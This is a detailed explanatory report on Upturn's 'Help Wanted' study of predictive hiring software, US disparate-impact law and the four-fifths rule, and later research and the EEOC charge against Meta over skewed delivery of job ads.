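# Upturn's "Help Wanted" report and its campaign for EEOC action on hiring algorithms

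## Upturn, the EEOC and the law on hiring discrimination

Upturn is a US nonprofit that studies how technology affects people's access to jobs, housing and credit, and presses government agencies to act on its findings. In December 2018 it published *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a study of the software that employers use to find, screen and choose workers. Rieke and Bogen called these products predictive hiring tools, because they use past data to make forecasts that guide a step in hiring, and concluded that bias will arise in them unless someone works to remove it. Upturn then took its case to the federal government, usually with other organizations. In 2021, Yu, Rieke and Duarte sent proposals to four federal officials in *Urging the Biden Administration to Address Technology’s Role in Hiring Discrimination*. Seven other organizations joined them, including the American Civil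 Liberties Union and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that mattered most to the campaign, enforces the federal laws against employment discrimination. Congress created it in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Up to five commissioners lead it, and it receives more than 88,000 complaints from workers each year, according to Olson and Savage in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (2026).

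### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The EEOC's main statute is Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It applies to employers and employment agencies, and covers job advertising as well as hiring and pay. Lawyers read it as prohibiting both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as an employer would by setting its software to discard applications from women. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. Most legal arguments about hiring software concern disparate impact, because a program that never receives an applicant's race or sex can still reject one group far more often than another.

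The Supreme Court established the disparate impact doctrine in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to success in the job, and both disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful because Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them. Congress wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII in 1991.

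A case under the 1991 text moves through three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out with the statutory language. (The office advises the executive branch on law, and its opinion is an attack on how the EEOC has applied the doctrine, part of a wider federal retreat since 2025.)

The complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough. In a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, where the cannery workers were mostly nonwhite and the better jobs mostly went to white workers, the Supreme Court required the plaintiffs to isolate the specific practice responsible. Congress kept that requirement in 1991. It is hard to meet when challenging software, because employers can combine tools from several vendors behind one application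 page, and Rieke and Bogen found it nearly impossible to tell from outside which ones a given employer had added.

If the complainant succeeds, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with ..." Title VII defines neither phrase. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, gives the example of a trucking company that turned down women for driving jobs solely because of a test. Many of the women had already done such work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test related to the job. It settled with the EEOC in 2021 for $500,000.

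An employer that proves business necessity can still lose if the complainant shows that an equally effective practice would do less harm and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative. For a paper test, the alternative might be another test already on the market, but for a predictive model it might be the same model trained on different data or with some inputs removed. A rejected applicant has no means of building such a model to show that it works. An unequal result is unlawful only if the employer fails at the second step or the complainant succeeds at the third.

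### The four-fifths rule

In the first step, investigators must decide whether a difference between groups is large enough to matter. They usually apply a rule of thumb from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC adopted in 1978 jointly with the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission. They divide each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass, by the rate of the group with the highest one. A result below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

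Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an online assessment, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women pass. The selection rates are 60% and 40%. Dividing 40% by 60% gives 0.67, which is below 0.80, so the rule flags the assessment.

Now suppose that only five men and five women take it, and that three men and two women pass. The rates are again 60% and 40%, and the ratio is again 0.67. If one more woman had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 1, whereas one more among the hundred women would have raised it only to 0.68. In a standard significance test with 100 people in each group, the gap of 20 percentage points is about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, so chance would seldom produce it. With five in each group, the gap is about 0.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The Guidelines therefore make allowance for large differences based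 on small numbers, and let investigators look at results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere.

Very large samples create the opposite problem. If 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.96, well above 0.80, but the gap is again about 2.8 standard errors and almost certainly real. Hiring software can easily process that many applicants. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, so a ratio above 0.80 does not rule out adverse impact. Raghavan and Kim observe in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that many computer scientists nonetheless use the ratio to measure legal compliance when they try to build fair models.

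Under what the Guidelines call the "bottom line," the enforcement agencies will not usually ask an employer to examine the individual parts of its selection process for a job if the whole process shows no adverse impact. A screening program that rejects too many women could therefore escape federal attention if a later stage of hiring evened out the totals.

### Validation, and the trouble with correlation

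If a procedure has an adverse impact, the Guidelines treat it as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by showing that it measures or predicts job performance. They accept three kinds of study. A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. A construct study shows that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. A criterion-related study shows that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of job performance. The threshold for significance is ordinarily 0.05, which means that chance alone would produce a relationship this strong no more than one time in twenty.

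Predictive software suits the criterion-related approach because it finds correlations, but it can also find them where no real relationship exists. In 1978 a psychologist typically had one test and a reason to expect it to work, whereas a machine-learning program may search through a thousand features of past employees. If none of those features had any real connection to performance, about 50 would still be statistically significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

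The Guidelines already address this part of the problem. They warn against choosing a few successful predictors from the many tested, and recommend large samples and cross-validation, which means checking a result on people whose data were not used to produce it. They also provide for close review of any procedure that has a large adverse impact and whose validity rests on a weak correlation in a large sample. They do not accept promotional literature or testimonials as evidence of validity, so an employer cannot rely on a vendor's brochure.

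These precautions catch chance correlations, but a real correlation can also carry discrimination. If supervisors rate men above women who do equally good work, a model trained on their ratings will accurately predict future ratings for both new and existing employees, because it has learned the supervisors' preference. The Guidelines do tell employers to examine performance measures for bias, and generally call for studies of unfairness where feasible, though they describe fairness as a "developing concept." They also let employers use length of service as a measure of success without a full job analysis if they can show its importance, so a model can be validated by predicting who stays, regardless of why people stay.

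Rieke and Bogen therefore thought a correlation did little to show whether a model was reproducing bias, and they wanted regulators and industrial psychologists to reconsider what validation should mean. Yu and colleagues later made the legal point more carefully for Upturn, warning that the Guidelines could be read as accepting correlation alone, even when it came from factors clearly unrelated to the work. This claim is easier to defend because the 1978 Guidelines contain many safeguards. But those safeguards depend on employers and investigators examining what produced a correlation that already appears to meet the test.

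The Guidelines also do not apply to discrimination based on age or disability. They exclude recruitment practices from their definition of a selection procedure, so they provide no method for judging software that determines who hears about a job, even though Title VII covers job advertising.

### What the EEOC can do

Most of the EEOC's investigations begin with a charge, a formal complaint of discrimination that a worker must usually file before suing in federal court. Once it has a charge, the agency can investigate and has a broad right to relevant evidence, including evidence the worker could not have obtained alone.

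The EEOC can investigate without a complaint from a worker. Under Title VII or the Americans with Disabilities Act, a commissioner can open a Commissioner charge. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Equal Pay Act, the agency can start a directed investigation without any charge. Those two laws cover age and unequal pay between the sexes, so if the agency suspects that a hiring program screens out Black applicants but has received no complaint, it would use a Commissioner charge.

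The EEOC can use some of its powers without accusing anyone. Section 705(g)(5) of Title VII authorizes it to make technical studies that serve the statute's purposes and to publish the results. As of 2021, according to Yu and colleagues, it had never used this power to find out which hiring technologies employers had adopted. It can also issue technical assistance documents, which explain how existing law applies without creating new binding rules.

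In 2018 Upturn asked the EEOC for regulations, but the Commission's power to issue them under Title VII is limited. The U.S. Code's section on Title VII regulations (1964) authorizes it to issue "suitable procedural regulations," which cover matters such as how to file a charge. The EEOC reads its powers the same way. Congress authorized it to write legislative regulations, which carry the force of law, on age, disability and genetic information. Under Title VII it can do so only on procedure, and any other regulation is interpretive and creates no new legal rights. *The EEOC's Identity Crisis* (Stemler and Prenkert, 2026) recommends, among other reforms, giving the EEOC substantive rulemaking authority under Title VII, which only Congress could do.

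So the EEOC could not have created a new duty under Title VII by its own rule, such as an annual bias audit of hiring software. *Help Wanted* asked for slightly less, recommending that the agency "begin to consider new regulations that interpret Title VII" in light of predictive tools. The EEOC could issue such regulations, although a court would remain free to read the statute differently. Interpretive regulations can still change what companies do. The Uniform Guidelines are also interpretive, and many employers and vendors have relied on them for decades to judge whether a test is fair and valid.

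### Why complaints miss hiring software

Rieke and Bogen wrote in 2018 that, in practice, the EEOC seldom investigated unless an individual complained. Relying on complaints suits workers who have reason to suspect discrimination, such as a manager's remark or the promotion of a less qualified colleague. But an applicant rejected by a program may get a form email or no answer, and has no reason to suspect that software made the decision. Someone who never saw the advertisement does not know the job existed.

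Even an applicant who suspected discrimination would struggle to pursue a claim. Selection rates can't be worked out from one rejection, and the employer or its vendor holds the figures needed for a four-fifths calculation. The Guidelines require employers to keep records of a procedure's impact, but these are for government inspection, not for applicants. A vendor may invoke trade secrecy, or argue that Title VII does not cover it because it only supplies a product and is not an employment agency. The EEOC also had a long backlog and little capacity for technically complex cases.

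In January 2021 the EEOC told Senator Michael Bennet that it had not acted on any complaint involving new hiring technologies. Yu and colleagues used this reply to argue for Commissioner charges and directed investigations. By itself, the absence of cases could mean either that the software was harmless or that nobody could detect the harm. Determining which would require evidence from a source other than complaints.

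The EEOC had recognized this in a July 2016 review of its work on systemic discrimination, which said that the agency needed more sources of information to decide where to enforce the law, and that research was needed on screening devices and tests. On October 13, 2016, the EEOC held a public meeting on big data in the workplace and its implications for equal employment law. The meeting was its main public step on the subject before *Help Wanted* appeared, and the EEOC published no report or guidance afterwards. Two years later, Rieke and Bogen asked it to publish at least a report.

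## What "Help Wanted" found about predictive hiring tools

Because complaints revealed so little about hiring software, Rieke and Bogen studied it through the companies that sell it. They attended industry conferences, read technical and social research, and examined the interfaces of popular products along with vendors' marketing, research papers and documentation. They then described about a dozen products in detail, chosen to illustrate different kinds of tool regardless of market share. They did not try to establish which employers used which products.

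This method can show how a vendor designed a tool to work, including what data it takes in, what it predicts and what a recruiter sees, but not what happened to applicants. Rieke and Bogen had no hiring records and ran no tests, so they relied on a product's design when they warned that it could disadvantage women. Much of the technical detail came from vendors, who had an interest in making their products sound clever and fair.

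### What the tools predict

"Help Wanted" divided hiring into four stages: sourcing (finding candidates), screening, interviewing and selection. At the sourcing stage, employers advertise jobs and use matching services, which recommend jobs to job seekers and candidates to employers. The main example of matching was ZipRecruiter, an online job board. When an employer there gives an applicant a "thumbs up," the software looks for similar people who have not applied and prompts them to apply. It judges similarity partly from résumés and partly from behavior on the site, so two people who have applied for many of the same jobs are treated as similar. If someone applies after a prompt, the employer sees a "great match" badge on the application.

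Each thumbs up therefore affects both who hears about the job and how their applications look when they arrive. ZipRecruiter reported that employers approved one applicant in six without the algorithm and one in three with it. Rieke and Bogen thought part of that gain probably came from not showing the posting to people the software rated less compatible. An employer who happened to approve mostly men at first could end up with a mostly male applicant pool and never learn whom the software had left out.

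Similar software ranks the jobs each user sees on a job site. If a woman qualified for senior jobs clicks on junior ones because she doubts herself, the site may show her fewer senior jobs. Even if a woman often clicks on management jobs, the site may show her fewer of them than it shows a comparable man, because other women with similar profiles clicked on junior jobs.

Screening tools sort applicants. Ideal, for instance, reads résumés and gives each applicant a letter grade from A to D. It learns to grade from the employer's past screening and hiring decisions, and managers can tell it whether they agree with a grade. If an employer has spent years passing over qualified Black applicants, the software will treat those applicants as examples of poor candidates.

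Pymetrics used online games instead. In one, red and green dots flash on the screen and the player must click only on the red ones. The game measures impulsivity, attention span and the ability to learn from mistakes. To build a model for a job, the employer has current employees play the games and tells Pymetrics which are its top performers. The software identifies the traits that distinguish those employees and scores each applicant on how closely they match. It automatically rejects anyone below the employer's threshold, though it may point them to other jobs. This avoids copying past hiring decisions, but someone still has to decide who counts as a top performer. Rieke and Bogen cited a McKinsey finding that only 14% of executives believed they could identify the high and low performers at their companies.

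For the interview stage, "Help Wanted" examined HireVue, whose customers ask applicants to record answers on video. In 2018 its software compared applicants' facial expressions, eye contact, tone of voice and word choice with those in the interview answers of successful employees. It gave each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and employers could automatically reject anyone below a chosen score. The report noted that speech recognition can perform poorly on regional and nonnative accents, and that facial analysis can struggle with the faces of women with darker skin. Better training data might fix both problems, but it would not answer critics who saw no credible causal link between a person's facial expressions and their work.

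HireVue has since stopped analyzing faces. In *Industry leadership*, the company's announcement of January 12, 2021, Zuloaga (2021) explained that visual data correlated far less with job performance than other parts of the assessment did, and added little once software could analyze language well. HireVue had made the change in March 2020, according to the Society for Human Resource Management article *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, had complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission a year before the announcement. EPIC (2021) reported that the company acknowledged the public outcry when it announced the decision. The timing is consistent with either the company's technical explanation or a response to public pressure.

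HireVue's stated reason does not address possible bias in supervisors' ratings. If facial expressions had predicted those ratings well, the same reasoning would have justified keeping them in the model. The company also continued to score what applicants said.

At the selection stage, Oracle's recruiting software predicts how likely a candidate is to accept an offer. The employer can change the salary, bonus or stock options and see how the prediction changes. If women have historically accepted lower pay, the software could predict that a particular woman is likely to accept it too. A growing number of laws bar employers from considering a candidate's past pay because doing so carries old pay gaps into the new job, but an employer who can predict past pay accurately doesn't need to ask about it.

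### Rejections, proxies and rankings

HireVue and many other vendors answered criticism by saying that their software only informs the people who make hiring decisions. Rieke and Bogen agreed that software seldom chooses whom to hire, but found that it often rejects candidates. Cutoff scores at Pymetrics and HireVue could screen people out, and a chatbot called Mya could discourage people from applying if their answers suggested a poor fit. A recruiter who reviews only the remaining candidates can't notice a good one whom the software removed.

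Vendors also pointed out that their software ignored race and sex. Deleting those fields does little if other data carry the same information. Rieke and Bogen gave the example of an employer that wanted to reduce turnover and found that distance from work best predicted how long workers stayed. Distance also correlated strongly with race, so a model that favored people living nearby would favor some racial groups without using racial data. Distance is a plausible reason for quitting a job, but models can also rely on traits with no obvious connection to the work. One résumé-screening company found that its model treated the name Jared and having played high school lacrosse as strong signs of success.

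Scores and rankings can do harm even when a tool passes a test for disparate impact. Suppose Black and white candidates pass an assessment at the same rate, but Black candidates tend to get slightly lower passing scores. Rieke and Bogen expected the Black candidates to fare worse over time, because recruiters look first at the people with the highest scores.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B take an assessment, and 20 from each group reach the pass mark of 75. Both pass rates are 20%, so the assessment satisfies the four-fifths rule. Of the people who pass in group A, ten score 82 and ten score 80. In group B, ten score 81 and ten score 79. The average scores of those who pass differ by only one point, but a recruiter who has time to call only the top ten scorers will call nobody from group B.

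A one-point difference on such a test may have no bearing on how well someone does the job, but here it determines who gets a call. An investigator could detect the problem by applying the four-fifths rule to the calls, which went to 10% of group A and nobody in group B. But a vendor testing its own software may have only the scores, and would need the employer's records to see whom the recruiter called. Real scores would usually overlap more, and group B would get some of the calls. Rieke and Bogen acknowledged that researchers knew too little about how recruiters respond to rankings.

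### Credit for vendors, and four recommendations

Rieke and Bogen took seriously the vendors' argument that human recruiters are biased too. They cited a review of field experiments from 1989 to 2015 in which white applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, with no sign that the gap shrank over time.

"Help Wanted" also praised Textio, which predicts the gender balance of the people who will respond to a job description and suggests wording changes, without judging individual applicants. It praised LinkedIn too, which had begun to reorder recruiters' search results so that each page showed the same proportion of women as the whole pool of matching candidates. In the example above, this method would put five people from each group in the first ten. LinkedIn did this only for gender, and Rieke and Bogen wanted vendors to extend it to other groups.

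HireVue and Pymetrics said they tested their models for differences between groups and adjusted them where they found any. Pymetrics had published the code of its testing tool, but not the models it built for employers. Rieke and Bogen welcomed this work but found almost no test that an outsider could check, and no vendor that appeared to test for differences by religion, national origin, disability or sexual orientation. HireVue later hired an outside auditor, O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which examined one ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. Zuloaga reported that the auditor concluded HireVue's assessments worked "as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues."

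"Help Wanted" made four recommendations. Vendors and employers should disclose far more about their tools and let independent auditors examine them. The EEOC should consider issuing interpretive regulations on predictive tools, or at least publish a report that candidly assesses whether the Uniform Guidelines are adequate for such tools. Regulators, researchers and industrial psychologists should reconsider what counts as validation. Ad platforms and job boards should recognize their influence over hiring and work to reduce bias, because they lagged behind assessment vendors in measuring it. Neither request to the EEOC required it to investigate a particular employer or vendor, which Upturn later urged it to do.

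### Does bias arise by default?

"Help Wanted" (2018) mainly claimed that bias will arise in predictive hiring tools "by default" unless someone takes active measures against it. A companion article, Upturn's *All the Ways Hiring Algorithms Can Introduce Bias*, limited the claim to "most" hiring algorithms. Both versions are about tools built in the usual way, and neither means that these tools are worse than recruiters.

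In May 2021 Upturn published a second study, *Essential Work* (Rieke, Janardan and colleagues, 2021). Between January 2020 and March 2021, its researchers submitted one online job application to each of 15 employers with more than 200,000 US workers, including Walmart, Amazon and McDonald's. Five of the employers gave tests, and all five used a personality test. In its personality test, Home Depot asked applicants whether littering in a park would bother them less if the park was already dirty. Only Walmart disclosed a result, telling the applicant that they had failed a test but not which one.

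Rieke and colleagues could not test the claim about default bias, because they could not see how any employer scored or ranked applications, and one application per employer could not have revealed a difference between groups. They did find that applicants for low-wage jobs still faced many older methods, such as personality tests and questions about availability, now delivered through software.

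Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) provided more direct evidence in *Hiring as Exploration*, which used records of 88,666 applications for business and data jobs at a Fortune 500 company whose recruiters rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage. They trained a standard model on past outcomes to predict which applicants would get and accept an offer if interviewed. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the people recruiters chose to interview, but only 4.2% of the model's choices. But an estimated 32% of the model's choices would have joined the company, compared with 10% of the recruiters' choices.

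Li and colleagues then built a model that gave applicants extra credit for uncertainty. When two people have the same predicted chance of success, this model ranks higher the one whose background is less familiar to the company, then learns from the result. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 24.3% of its choices, and its estimated hiring rate was 27%. The ordinary design more than halved these groups' share of interviews, and a deliberate change of design reversed that effect with a modest loss in hiring rate, which is consistent with Upturn's claim. But both models chose more women than the recruiters did, so the ordinary design did not harm every disadvantaged group. Neither model screened real applicants, and success meant being hired by this company, so any bias among its interviewers would affect the measure.

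Pymetrics is a harder test because it had taken active measures to mitigate bias. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics's models had scored for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

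The result changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as they believe the federal guidelines require. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% showed adverse impact on Black applicants, even after a correction for the number of positions tested. Black applicants had sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions. Combined totals can hide such differences. If a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still be equal.

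Pymetrics' debiasing therefore left substantial disparities in a minority of positions. Bommasani and colleagues probably undercounted these disparities, because only 40% of applicants gave their race. They did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, so an employer might still be able to justify the results. They also could not compare the results with recruiters' decisions on the same applicants. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would produce. No employer could detect this harm from its own figures alone. Pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so a poor performance can count against them at several companies.

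With a large language model, an employer can screen applicants without first training software on its own records. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told 14 such models to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to advance invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Kline, Rose and Walters had measured a gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment with 108 large employers. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

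Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align their models with human values first overcorrected for the bias and later brought the models closer to neutrality. However, only one model represents the earlier period, and a test that changes only the name can't detect proxies such as distance from work. Still, an employer can't assume which group an untested model will favor, and a preference in either direction is unequal treatment.

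Software has sometimes done better than recruiters in direct comparisons. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same recorded interviews with more than 3,000 real applicants for technology jobs. The tool gave women and underrepresented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. In shortlists based on its scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority candidates over 7 points higher. Its scores were also generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' of applicants' employment and seniority a year later. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer influenced how recruiters scored the rest.

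Software can also conduct the interview and leave the judgment to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to interviews with a recruiter or an AI voice agent. Recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. They also reported gender discrimination half as often, according to *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Chicago Booth, Jabarian's business school. Because the AI only gathered information, these results are more informative about the weaknesses of human interviewers than about bias in predictive models.

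In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues gave some recruiters reports from AI interviews and others only résumés and résumé scores. Of the candidates shortlisted with the reports, 46% passed a final interview with a manager who did not know which group they came from, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without the reports. Two of the researchers worked for the vendor. In both experiments, about 75% of the applicants invited to the AI interview did not complete it.

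Avery and colleagues measured how many applicants drop out because of the interview itself. Requiring a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points compared with no interview, while requiring a live online interview cut it by 17 points. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. A bias audit of only the AI tool's scores would show that the tool favored women more than recruiters did, but it would leave out the women who dropped out before being scored.

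## How job ads reach skewed audiences, and the charge against Meta

An audit of a hiring tool's scores also leaves out everyone who never heard about the job. "Help Wanted" had warned that ad platforms lagged behind other vendors in measuring bias. On December 1, 2022, Upturn and the law firm Gupta Wessler filed an EEOC charge against Meta, which owns Facebook, on behalf of Real Women in Trucking, a nonprofit founded by women truck drivers.

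### How Facebook chooses who sees an ad

Two decisions determine who sees a job ad on Facebook. In audience selection, the employer chooses which users are eligible to see the ad, such as adults near Raleigh who are interested in job hunting. In ad delivery, Facebook chooses which of those users see it.

Until 2019, employers could discriminate openly on Facebook by choosing who saw their job ads. Facebook had every advertiser select the age, gender and location of its audience, so a company could show a job ad only to men aged 18 to 40. In 2018 the Communications Workers of America, a union, joined several workers and the American Civil Liberties Union in filing dozens of charges against employers that had excluded women or older people. In 2019 the EEOC found in a number of these cases that the employers had violated Title VII or the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, according to the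 later charge against Meta, *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi, 2022).

Facebook settled with the union and civil rights groups in March 2019. It agreed to move ads for jobs, housing and credit into a separate portal, where every audience must include adults of all ages and genders and cover a radius of at least 15 miles. Employers can still narrow an audience by interest, but they choose from several hundred interests instead of tens of thousands. Facebook also agreed to scan for job ads placed outside the portal. According to Claims Journal (2022), the Justice Department pointed out three years later that the settlement did not address ad delivery.

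Delivery works through auctions. Whenever Facebook can show a user an ad, it runs an auction among the ads for which that user is eligible, and the ad with the highest total value wins. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

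The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. It can skew who sees an ad. Suppose a trucking company targets everyone and bids $2 per click, and Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Leaving quality scores aside, the ad is worth 6 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 4 cents in one for a woman's. If the best rival ad is worth 5 cents in every auction, the trucking ad is shown only to men, even though women's predicted click rate is two-thirds that of men.

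In practice, predictions and rival bids vary from user to user, so some women would see the ad. But the auction can turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a much larger difference in the audience. Facebook also learns from clicks as an ad runs. If few women see the ad, few can click on it, and Facebook gets little evidence that its prediction for women was too low. As on the job sites that "Help Wanted" described, a woman can miss an ad because of how other women have behaved.

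Ad prices can skew an audience too. Women are often more expensive to reach because more advertisers compete for them. Lambrecht and Tucker ran ads for science and technology careers that they intended to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw them for this reason, according to the review of earlier audits in *Into the Unknown* (2026).

### Experiments with identical audiences

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), including Bogen and Rieke of Upturn, bought ads for 11 kinds of job in *Discrimination through optimization* to isolate Facebook's part in the outcome. They ran the ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy, and linked each to real job listings. The ad for each job had five versions, four with a picture of a Black or white man or woman and one with no people in it. Because all the ads competed with the same advertisers for the same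 users, that competition could not explain differences in who saw them.

The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for taxi companies one that was 75% Black. (Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers inferred it from location.)

Ali and colleagues tested whether users' early reactions to the ads caused these differences. They took pictures likely to interest mostly men or mostly women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When they targeted all US users, the ads with hidden "male" pictures still reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the hidden "female" pictures. Users could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had almost certainly classified the pictures and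 predicted who would be interested.

Ali and colleagues claimed to describe only their own ads, not job ads in general. They also left Facebook a possible defense, since more men than women may have lumber industry experience, and Title VII permits some preferences based on real job qualifications.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested that defense in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They paired ads for jobs that require similar qualifications at companies whose workforces differ. For example, Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but men made up 98% of the drivers at Domino's and less than half of those at Instacart. The two ads should reach similar proportions of women if a platform chose viewers by their qualifications, but the Instacart ad should reach a larger share of women if the platform reproduced the existing workforces. The other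 pairs were ads for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealership and a jeweler.

The researchers ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, the two audiences differed significantly by gender in all nine trials. The Domino's ads reached a higher share of men than the Instacart ads, and the Netflix ads reached a higher share of women than the Nvidia ads. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant difference, and the ninth barely passed the threshold for significance. The LinkedIn result is less certain because LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender. The researchers had to infer it from viewers' counties, which LinkedIn withheld for roughly a third or more of the views.

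Employers usually ask a platform to find people who will apply, so Facebook could blame them for any skew. Imana and colleagues therefore reran the Facebook ads with the goal of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but they remained significant in at least two of the three trials for every pair. The employer's choice of goal can make the skew worse, but it does not explain all of it.

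This design controls for qualifications but not for men's and women's preferences. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad. If so, Facebook predicted clicks accurately, but those predictions aren't evidence of who can do the job.

### What the charge alleged

The researchers in both experiments bought the ads themselves, but Romer-Friedman, of Gupta Wessler, and Ebadolahi, of Upturn, collected more than 75 ads that real employers had run from 2020 to 2022. The employers had left these ads open to all genders aged 18 and over. An ad for a fleet mechanic in Chicago reached an audience that was over 99% male, while an ad for an administrative assistant at a school reached one that was 2% male. Users aged 55 and over were 9% of the mechanic ad's audience and 6% of the school ad's, although they made up more than 28% of Facebook users interested in job hunting.

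The lawyers also found a few ads that still excluded older people outright, nearly three years after Facebook said it had carried out the 2019 settlement. In September 2022 the Portland Bureau of Transportation ran an ad for engineers that was limited to people aged 25 to 54. Facebook showed the ad at least 30,000 times before taking it down.

The lawyers argued that Title VII covers Meta, even though it is not the employer, because Facebook is an employment agency. The law defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes to procure workers for employers or job opportunities for workers, with or without pay. Facebook identifies people who are looking for work, decides which of them will hear about a job and sends them to the employer's website to apply.

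In an earlier lawsuit, Facebook had compared itself to a newspaper that prints classified ads. Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi cited in response a 1972 case in which a federal court in Mississippi held that a newspaper could be liable as an employment agency if it actively sorted job ads, for example into "male" and "female" columns. The EEOC's own guidance makes the same distinction between printing ads and controlling them. The lawyers argued that Facebook goes further than the newspaper, because women in 1972 could still read the men's column, while Facebook users may never see the ads directed away from them.

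They accused Meta of disparate treatment for directly using gender and age to deliver job ads, and of disparate impact for using other data that correlate with gender and age. They also cited state laws against aiding discrimination and the fact that Meta advertises its own jobs on Facebook, which makes it an employer for those ads.

The employment agency theory is plausible but uncertain. Imana and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether Title VII applies to ad platforms. Meta might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for content others publish. That defense is weaker if Meta's own algorithm, rather than the employer's ad, produced the discrimination.

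### Testing the truck-driver ad

The main example in the charge is an ad for truck drivers around Durham and Raleigh, North Carolina. Men were 94% of the people who saw it and women were 5%, whereas women were 54.6% of US Facebook users interested in job hunting.

Dividing each group's share of the audience by its share of job hunters gives 0.09 for women and 2.07 for men, a ratio of 0.04. The four-fifths rule does not formally apply to job ads, but the ratio is far below its threshold of 0.8.

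The comparison assumes that the people eligible to receive this ad had the same mix of men and women as job hunters nationwide. That could be wrong if the employer selected a mostly male audience, so Romer-Friedman and Ebadolahi checked the interests employers could use to narrow an audience. Even among users interested in trucks, 41% were women. With that group as the baseline, the ratio rises only to 0.08, so an employer's choice of this interest cannot explain the result.

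But employers could also upload a list of specific people, as Imana and colleagues did for their own job ads in 2021. A trucking company that uploaded a list of its past drivers would probably have started with a mostly male audience. The lawyers did not address this possibility.

A second problem is that neither baseline measures who is qualified to drive a truck. The ad would satisfy the four-fifths rule if women were no more than about 6% of the relevant pool. The actual share could be that low if the job required a commercial driver's license, but this is much less likely if the company trained beginners. Licenses do not explain the skew in some of the other ads. Women were 3% of the audience for a landscaping ad, although they were 49% of users interested in landscaping.

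The 75 ads are also not a random sample, so they cannot show how often delivery skews job ads in general. Facebook's public Ad Library gives the age and gender of an ad's audience only for ads about "issues, elections or politics," so the lawyers could study only job ads that carried this label, sometimes by mistake. By comparison, more than 34,000 active job ads on Facebook contained the word "hiring" on a single day in November 2022.

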